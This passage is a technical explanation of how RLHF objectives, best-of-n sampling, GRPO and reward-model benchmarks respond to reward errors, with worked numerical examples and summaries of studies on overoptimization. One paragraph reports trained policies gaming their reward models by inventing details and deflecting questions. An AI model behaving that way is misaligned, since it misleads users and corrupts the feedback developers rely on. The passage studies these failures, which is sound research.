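Developers don't want the language model to maximize the learned reward at any cost. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π produces, and β is the weight of the penalty. A larger β here means weaker optimization, whereas a larger inverse temperature β for softmax agents means stronger optimization.

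Training is also short. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that developers commonly stop after a few passes through the prompts, because the true reward can fall if they continue. The model learns only from the responses it samples. If it samples eight responses to a prompt, a response with a 0.1% probability will be among them less than 1% of the time.

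To see what this does to a shared optimum, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with the scores from the three-action example:

| Response | True score | Learned score | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 0.4995 |
| Third | 0 | 9 | 0.4995 |

The first response is best under both rewards, but the reference model almost never produces it. A single response from the reference model has an average true score of 4.51.

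### What the KL-penalized optimum depends on

For each prompt, one policy maximizes the penalized objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that this is the maximum, we take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

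This policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contrasts this property with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an optimal policy can be deterministic. So even perfect training on the penalized objective normally doesn't produce a policy that is optimal for the reward alone.

In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy under the learned reward gives the third response 99.4% of the time and the first 0.5% of the time. Its average true score is 0.06. The optimal policy under the true reward gives the second response 99.4% of the time and scores 9.00.

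The difference comes from the reference probabilities. Always giving a response with reference probability p produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 0.69 for the third response and 6.91 for the first. The first response's learned reward is only 1 higher, so switching to it is worthwhile only if β is below 1/6.21, or about 0.16. At β = 0.1, the average true score from optimizing the learned reward rises to 9.78.

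The penalty can be useful for the same reason. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the learned reward is highest for the worst of three responses, which has a reference probability of 2%. The penalty keeps a moderately optimized model away from that response, but it discourages all rare responses, including good ones.

#### Which rewards have the same optimum

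The equation for r(x, y) also shows that, at a fixed β, the policy π* determines the reward except for the term β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Two rewards therefore have the same penalized optimum if and only if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this fact to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Every class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one of the form β · log(π / π_ref), so a policy can represent the reward.

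Comparisons can in principle supply a reward that is accurate enough. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. If people really choose this way, unlimited comparisons covering all responses determine the reward up to a function of the prompt. But the scale comes from the assumed amount of noise in people's choices. If they choose more consistently than the formula assumes for their true rewards, the learned differences will be too large.

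As with the softmax agent, ordering equivalence is therefore not enough unless the developer also adjusts β. In the example, multiplying the learned reward by 10 raises the average true score at β = 1 from 0.06 to 9.78. Adjusting β does not help if the learned reward's scale is too large for some prompts and too small for others, because every prompt has the same β.

### What best-of-n depends on

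Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training. The language model produces n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest learned score. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to that prompt, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change it, even if the function differs between prompts.

Ranking individual responses correctly is a weaker requirement than ordering equivalence, which also concerns policies that mix responses. The scores (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) rank three responses identically. But always giving the second response is better than tossing a coin between the first and third under the first set of scores (9 against 5), and worse under the second (1 against 5). Best-of-n compares only individual responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair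 of responses correctly is always optimal for it.

A reward that only has the right best response can do badly. Take best-of-4 in the example, with the learned reward:

- At least one of the four samples is the first response with probability 1 − 0.999⁴ = 0.4%.
- All four are the second response with probability 0.4995⁴ = 6.2%.
- In the remaining 93.4% of cases, the third response wins.

The expected true score is 0.004 × 10 + 0.062 × 9 = 0.60. With the true reward, the second response wins in those 93.4% of cases, and the expected true score is 8.44. A user would do better with a single random response than by relying on the learned reward.

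| Number of samples n | True score, selecting by true reward | True score, selecting by learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 8.44 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 9.02 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 9.06 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 9.63 | 6.32 |

With the learned reward, it takes about 600 samples to get back to the average score of a single one.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) limits how much ranking the best response correctly can improve best-of-n results. If two reward models produce the same true scores everywhere except in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true scores. Here δ is 0.001 and the range is 10, so ranking the best response correctly adds at most 0.04 to the best-of-4 score.

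#### When more samples make things worse

Gui and colleagues also analyze which errors at the top of the ranking make best-of-n worse as the number of samples grows. They treat the learned score as the true score plus an independent error. If the errors are Gaussian, more samples keep helping. If large errors are much more common, as in a Student-t distribution, extreme scores eventually reflect the error more than the quality of the response, and the result falls back toward that of a random choice. If errors are instead largest for bad responses, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice. In one simulated case where more samples hurt, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

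They also tested real reward models on 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None of the four models showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. In wider tests on public data, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. A pattern as bad as the three-response example is therefore possible, but these results give no reason to think it is typical.

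### What group-normalized gradients depend on

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method used for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the advantages do not change if we add a constant to all rewards or multiply them by a positive number. GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, so the constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts.

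In groups of two, only the ranking matters, because the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their rewards are. In larger groups, the relative distances between rewards matter too. If a group contains each response from the example once, the true reward gives them advantages of 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, while the learned reward gives them 0.82, −1.41 and 0.59.

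Normalization corrects for reward scales that vary between prompts, but it also discards information. A prompt where the responses differ in reward by 0.1 influences training as much as one where they differ by 10. This can matter if the network cannot improve on both prompts at once. If all rewards in a group are nearly equal, normalization also turns small errors in them into large differences in advantage.

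Scale matters again when developers add several rewards before normalizing the total. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this for a medical model trained on both pass/fail criteria and continuous reward-model scores. To put the rewards on a common scale, its method measures each reward's distribution on the model's responses before GRPO training, then uses those fixed measurements to normalize the reward during training.

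The methods tolerate these changes to the learned reward:

| Method | Changes that have no effect |
|---|---|
| KL-penalized optimum at fixed β | Adding a number that depends only on the prompt |
| Group-normalized gradients | Adding such a number, or multiplying by a positive number that depends only on the prompt |
| Best-of-n, or group-normalized gradients with groups of two | Any strictly increasing function, chosen separately for each prompt |

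None of them tolerates an exchange of scores between the second and third responses, although this exchange leaves the best response unchanged.

### What happens before training converges

Training usually ends early, so its first steps may matter more than the policy it would eventually reach. For these steps, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that the average of any property of the responses changes in proportion to that property's covariance with the reward, measured over the current model's responses to the same prompt.

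Under the reference model, the covariance between the true score and the learned reward across the three responses is −20.2. The corresponding quantity for training on the true reward is the variance of the true score, which is 20.3. The first steps of training on the learned reward therefore lower the true score about as fast as the first steps on the true reward would raise it. The shared best response contributes almost nothing to either number because the model very rarely produces it.

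Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained versions of a reward model that gave more or less credit for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts in advance, then did 54 training runs of 200 steps each from six starting points. Response length stayed under control in six of the eight versions, and in those six the covariance explained 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length.

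#### How far training gets

In the same experiments, training stayed far from the KL-penalized optimum. With β = 0.005, the coefficient that links covariance to the change in behavior would be 1/β = 200 at the optimum, but after 200 training steps it was between 41 and 49.

Longer runs did not close the gap. Near the optimum, dividing β by four should quadruple the eventual change in behavior. When Wang and colleagues reduced β from 0.01 to 0.0025 and trained for 400 steps, the estimated eventual change grew only from 3.9 to 7.4. They conjecture that training adds its own regularizing effect. In a later test, the data fit this explanation when the formatting reward went up, but not when it went down.

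Early results can also mislead a developer who is choosing between reward models. Wang and colleagues ranked six of their edited reward models by how much each changed the gap between the original reward model's score and the scores from two stronger models. Their forecast had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking at steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The order did not reverse when they replaced the reward model with one of three others, all trained on more data, so the problem does not affect every change of reward.

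#### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank all responses correctly and still be a poor choice for training. Razin and colleagues prove that as the *reward variance* falls, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. Reward variance is the variance of the learned reward over the model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If all likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if they are ranked correctly.

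One experiment tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models, all normalized to the same overall scale. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. One of the training rewards ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but scored them closer together. Its accuracy was 100%, compared with 59% to 66% for the ordinary reward models on the language model's own responses, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly.

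| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the model's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and one of them was built to be accurate but slow. Training with accurate rewards also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence. But during the first two epochs, one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself did.

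The perfectly accurate reward would have been ideal for best-of-n, which ignores the distances between scores. The best reward model for selecting responses therefore may not be the best for training.

#### Getting stuck near a mediocre response

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that training can concentrate on a bad response and stay there for a long time, even when the learned and true rewards share an optimum. This can happen when the bad response has a learned reward above the current average but below that of the best response, and the model is much more likely to produce it than the best one. The rarer the best response is at the start, the longer this lasts, with no upper limit.

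The third response in the example fits this description. Suppose the policy stores a separate number for each response and follows the exact gradient of the learned reward, without a penalty. By the time the third response reaches a probability of 99%, the probability of the first response, which both rewards rank highest, has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

Training on the true reward can also stall near the second response, where the loss is only 1. Shang and colleagues therefore call some errors beneficial. A very low learned reward for the second response would keep the policy from settling there, as the reward (10, 0, 0) did for the softmax agent. They also prove that wrong rewards for very unlikely responses have almost no effect over a limited period of training. By the same reasoning, a correct reward for such a response helps little.

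They demonstrated a related effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO to write responses that satisfied two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. The best responses are the same under both rewards. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases with one easier constraint, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither reward was better in every case.

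A model can learn from a rare good response only if it sometimes produces one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured how often models, before reinforcement learning, solved a problem at least once in k attempts. Models that did better on this measure generally did better after reinforcement learning, although this comparison alone doesn't show why.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

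Benchmarks usually test a reward model on fixed sets of responses and report how often it scores the correct one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score one correct response higher than three incorrect ones.

How the learned reward orders the three incorrect responses does not affect the result. If the first response in the example were correct and the other two were among the incorrect ones, the learned reward (10, 0, 9) would pass, as would the true reward. A single test item therefore checks for something close to a shared optimum, over only four responses. A large benchmark is more informative because different items compare responses of different quality.

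#### Best-of-n and training give different answers

Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 sampling. The same language model generated all the responses, using prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between average scores was 0.87.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, using the common algorithm PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly indicated poor training results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results, with task averages close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences.

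Those results came from reward models built on the same line of models as the language model. When the reward model came from a different line, or its training prompts differed from those used in PPO, performance dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

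Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy on fixed responses only weakly predicts training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward in the main tests. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the rise in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

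They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors when all the worse responses score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to move toward those responses. This usually improved the correlation, but it was still weak.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same language model but used different reward models with similar benchmark scores. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other.

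#### Testing on the model's own responses

Best-of-n performance can also be hard to predict from a reward model's benchmark accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining an image-caption reward model on verified outputs from the captioning model improved its selections but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best sample from the model it will be used with.

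Wang and colleagues suggest sampling about 16 responses per prompt from the current model and scoring them with the old and new reward models. The covariance between a behavior and the difference in scores then predicts how that behavior will change early in training. A developer who also wants to predict the true score needs a trusted way to score these samples, but only has to use it on a limited number of them.

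This test is more relevant than checking whether the two rewards share a best response. It is also more practical, because there are far too many possible responses to search for the best one. But the forecast applies only to the current model, so the developer has to repeat the measurement as training changes the model's responses.

### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that the rise and fall predicted by Goodhart's law also occurs in language models. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the learned reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, rose and then fell. For best-of-n, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes their finding as a curve with a positive term in √(log n) and a negative term in log n, which outweighs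 the positive term once n is large enough.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on preferences show similar declines, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to training, which moves the policy toward responses where the reward model has to extrapolate.

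In the experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), each reward model rewarded some feature it could not verify, and the trained policies learned to supply that feature. One policy invented specific details, and another deflected questions. Two general remedies, penalizing length and combining reward models from different families, lowered the quality ratings from a separate judge. Frequent, mild checks by a stronger reward model raised them.

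A reward with the right optimum can produce the reverse of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve. In the best-of-n example, the true score falls from 4.51 to a minimum of about 0.11 at n = 9, then slowly recovers. A developer who tested only up to n = 16 would see a decline and might blame too much optimization. Using fewer samples would be the right choice in practice, because generating hundreds per prompt usually takes too much compute. But the developer would be wrong to conclude that the reward model fails to rank the best response highest.

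### When changes in the dynamics matter

A language model that only writes text acts in an environment with fixed dynamics. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is always the old text with that token added. These dynamics are the same during training and after release, so the theorems that rule out guaranteed transfer to new dynamics do not apply. S′-redistribution also has no effect, because each action from a given state has only one possible next state.

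New prompts change the agent's starting state but not the dynamics, meaning the effects of its actions. A reward model may still score responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately because it was trained on too little similar data. Training it on comparisons for those prompts can correct these errors, whereas no amount of data from one environment can remove the ambiguity about new dynamics.

When a language model searches the web, runs a program or sends a message, the next state includes a result that the model does not control. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum then no longer applies to the complete record, including tool results, because training can change how often the model searches but not how often a given search succeeds. The optimal policy depends on an average over the possible results, so rewards that differ by S′-redistribution again lead to the same behavior as long as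 the tool stays the same.

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory, which is correct 40% of the time, or search first, which raises that to 50%. A reward model gives 0.4 for answering from memory and 0.5 for searching. These scores match the average true reward for each choice, and an agent trained on them learns to search. If the search tool later deteriorates, so that answers after searching are correct only 20% of the time, the learned reward for searching is still 0.5. An agent that continues to optimize the learned reward will keep searching, although answering from memory is now twice as likely to succeed.

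Scoring the final answer would avoid this error, because the score would fall when searches began to fail. But a score that depends on tool results has to be right for each result, not just on average. Best-of-n requires this even if the tool never changes, because it compares individual runs after the results are known.

Multi-turn conversations raise the same issue because the user's replies are part of the dynamics. If a developer trains the model with simulated users who answer every clarifying question, a reward model that scores each turn may learn to score such questions highly. Asking them would be much less valuable with real users who ignore the questions or leave, but the learned score would not change.
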